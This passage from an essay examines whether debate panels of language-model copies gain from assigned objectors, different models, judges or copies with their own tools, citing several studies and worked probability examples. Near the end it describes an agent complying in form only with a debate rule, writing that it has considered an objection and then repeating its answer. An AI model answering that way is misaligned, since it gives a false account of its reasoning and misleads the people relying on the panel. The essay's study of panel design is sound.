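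Copies in an ordinary same-model panel do have identical weights and evidence, but they needn't produce identical text. Telling a copy to disagree changes its input, and so changes which answers it is likely to give. Suppose that a copy working alone on the shop-price problem answers 48 with probability 0.6, 50 with probability 0.3 and 60 with probability 0.1. If it must reject 48 and the other probabilities keep their proportions, it will defend 50, the right answer, 75% of the time. In about 17% of panels of five copies working alone, no copy would answer 50 at Round 0, and an objector could then supply that answer.

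However, the same instruction works just as well against a right answer. If the probabilities of 48 and 50 are swapped and the panel settles on 50, the objector will defend 48 in 75% of cases and 60 in the rest. In both situations, the objector raises answers that the model was already fairly likely to give, and a vote over more samples would also reveal them. The panel can't tell from the objector's choice of answer whether its own answer is right.

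An assigned copy can add a rival answer and an argument for it, but it doesn't add independent evidence about which answer is right. The argument is useful only if the other agents can check it more reliably than they solved the original problem. Liang's rolling-circle example shows that this can happen. On Qian's opinion questions, forced opposition mostly drew disagreement in return and changed few answers. The conclusion that an assigned copy adds only the form of dissent is too sweeping, but it is close to the truth when the other agents can't check the objection.

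Nemeth's explanation for the weakness of devil's advocates may apply less to copies. Her participants knew that the advocate was playing a role, but Qian's forced challenger did not reveal its instruction. Experimenters could easily repeat her experiment with copies by showing agents the same objection and changing only one sentence, about whether its writer had been told to disagree.

### Criticism can bring out what copies already know

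Defenders of assigned opposition could reply that a model can often improve on its first answer. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, copies changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong just by reconsidering them. An objection might prompt the same reconsideration.

But this benefit doesn't require an opponent, so assigned opposition has to do better than self-reflection to be worth the extra work. The prompt matters too, because telling a model to look for particular kinds of error might be more useful than just asking it to think again.

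Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, made a similar comparison with people. They asked 45 design students to improve a city's website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reviewed their own work without guidance, some followed written steps for considering conflicts between the people affected, and others read objections from a language-model agent. The written steps covered the same material as the agent's instructions.

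Students who used the agent and students who followed the written steps both reported more reconsideration, and improved more of their existing ideas, than students who had no guidance. Those who used the agent also generated and discarded more ideas than those who followed the written steps. But the written steps provided much of the benefit without an opponent. The study measured what students reported and how they changed their proposals, so it doesn't establish that their final designs were better.

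An opponent also has less to bring out when the copies all hold the same facts. In an ordinary debate, every copy receives the whole question, as in the hidden-profile condition where every member had all the information. Those groups of people always chose the best candidate, because the only difficulty was putting the facts together. Copies can have all the facts and still reason badly from them, and sharing facts doesn't fix that.

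### A copy has no career to lose

A human critic may stay silent for fear of angering a superior. A copy has no job, reputation or friendships in the group to lose, so it is better protected than any officer or employee could be. The software can also make it object every time.

This advantage is small in a panel made up only of copies, because copies don't conform mainly out of fear of reprisal. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, an agent that alone had the right answer nearly always gave it up after reading its peers' reasoning. Such an agent needs protection from being talked out of its answer, for example a rule that its Round 0 answer stays on record and receives a reply.

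An agent that disagrees at Round 0 is also the closest thing to an authentic dissenter among copies, because it gave its answer without being told to oppose anyone. If a panel already has such an agent, requiring the others to respond to its argument may help more than appointing a devil's advocate.

A language model's lack of a career may matter more when it joins a group of people. In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee and colleagues propose a system that lets someone send a dissenting view privately to a language model, which presents it to the group as its own. The group hears a real disagreement without the dissenter having to take the social risk of voicing it. The paper describes a design and doesn't test whether it improves decisions.

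Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested a model that wrote its own objections. They divided 48 people into 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member whose bonus the seniors controlled. Every group made one decision without the model and one with GPT-4o posting a counterargument after about every eight messages.

On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55, and with the decision from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak without suffering for it, rose from 5.38 to 5.65, but the increase was not statistically significant. Junior members felt much less safe than seniors in both conditions. The decisions had no right answer, so the higher satisfaction doesn't mean that groups chose better.

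### Different evidence and tools

The argument from identical evidence fails if the software gives one copy a tool the others don't have, as Qian suggests. That copy still has the same weights, but by searching a database, running a program or using a calculator, it can report a fact the others had not worked out.

If one copy can read the whole file, splitting it among five gives the panel the extra task of pooling the evidence, which groups can do badly. In the 2006 hidden-profile study, groups whose members each had part of the information chose the best candidate in 35% of cases (40 of 116), compared with 100% when everyone had all of it. Giving copies separate evidence helps when it adds to what the panel would otherwise have, or when the material is too long for a single copy to use well.

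The Agranat Commission's main proposals followed similar reasoning. An analysis unit in the Mossad or the foreign ministry could have gathered and weighed information separately, whereas a critic inside military intelligence mainly reviewed that organisation's own work. The internal critic was presumably easier to accept because it left the other powers of military intelligence intact. Assigned opposition is also easy to add to a debate between copies of a model, since it takes only a sentence in a prompt.

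### Human advocates share assumptions too

Human devil's advocates are often insiders, so it would be unfair to compare copies with an ideal outsider. A promoter of the faith was a Catholic official, and the Israeli unit belongs to the organisation it criticises. Such advocates often share the training, reports and many of the assumptions of the people they challenge. The September 2023 warnings show that an insider can still reject a central belief. They may also show that the same person can miss a possibility that nobody around them has considered.

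Still, people in one organisation usually differ more than copies do. They have worked in different places and remember different failures, and an officer can telephone someone who has seen something new. Human advocates also share assumptions, which can reduce devil's advocacy in institutions to a ritual, but that is no reason to think debate between copies works any better.

### The tests applied to debate

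The table applies the six tests to the proposed fixes. The last column covers a copy that also has its own tool or source of information.

| Test | Copy told to object | Different model | Copy as judge | Copy with its own tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | No | Partly, from different training | No | Yes |
| Independent judgment | No, it must oppose | Yes, at Round 0 | Partly | Partly |
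| Duty to answer | Only if the prompts impose one | Only if the prompts impose one | Not before its verdict | Only if the prompts impose one |
| Access to the decision-maker | Yes | Yes | It decides | Yes |
| Protection from reprisal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power to change the outcome | One vote at most | One vote | Yes | One vote, unless a failed check blocks the answer |

Copies most easily pass the tests of access and protection, which are often the hardest for people. Debate software delivers every message to every agent, and no agent can punish another. Giving a copy a persona or telling it to object adds no separate evidence. A judge has the power that the Israeli unit seems to have lacked, but without separate evidence it can also do harm. In *Minority Sentinel*, GPT-4o as judge overturned more right majorities than wrong ones.

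An ordinary debate prompt is a poor imitation of a duty to answer objections. It asks agents to consider their peers' responses, and an agent can comply by writing "I have considered this objection" and repeating its answer. A stricter rule would require the agent to identify the disputed step and either redo it or send it to a calculator. The software could then withhold the panel's answer until it matched the result of the check.

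The usefulness of such a rule would depend on how selectively it stops answers. Suppose that 30% of a panel's unanimous answers are wrong, and that the rule stops 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It would stop 21.5% of the unanimous answers, and about 84% of those it stopped would be wrong. If an agent were ordered to object to every answer, only 30% of its objections would be to wrong answers.
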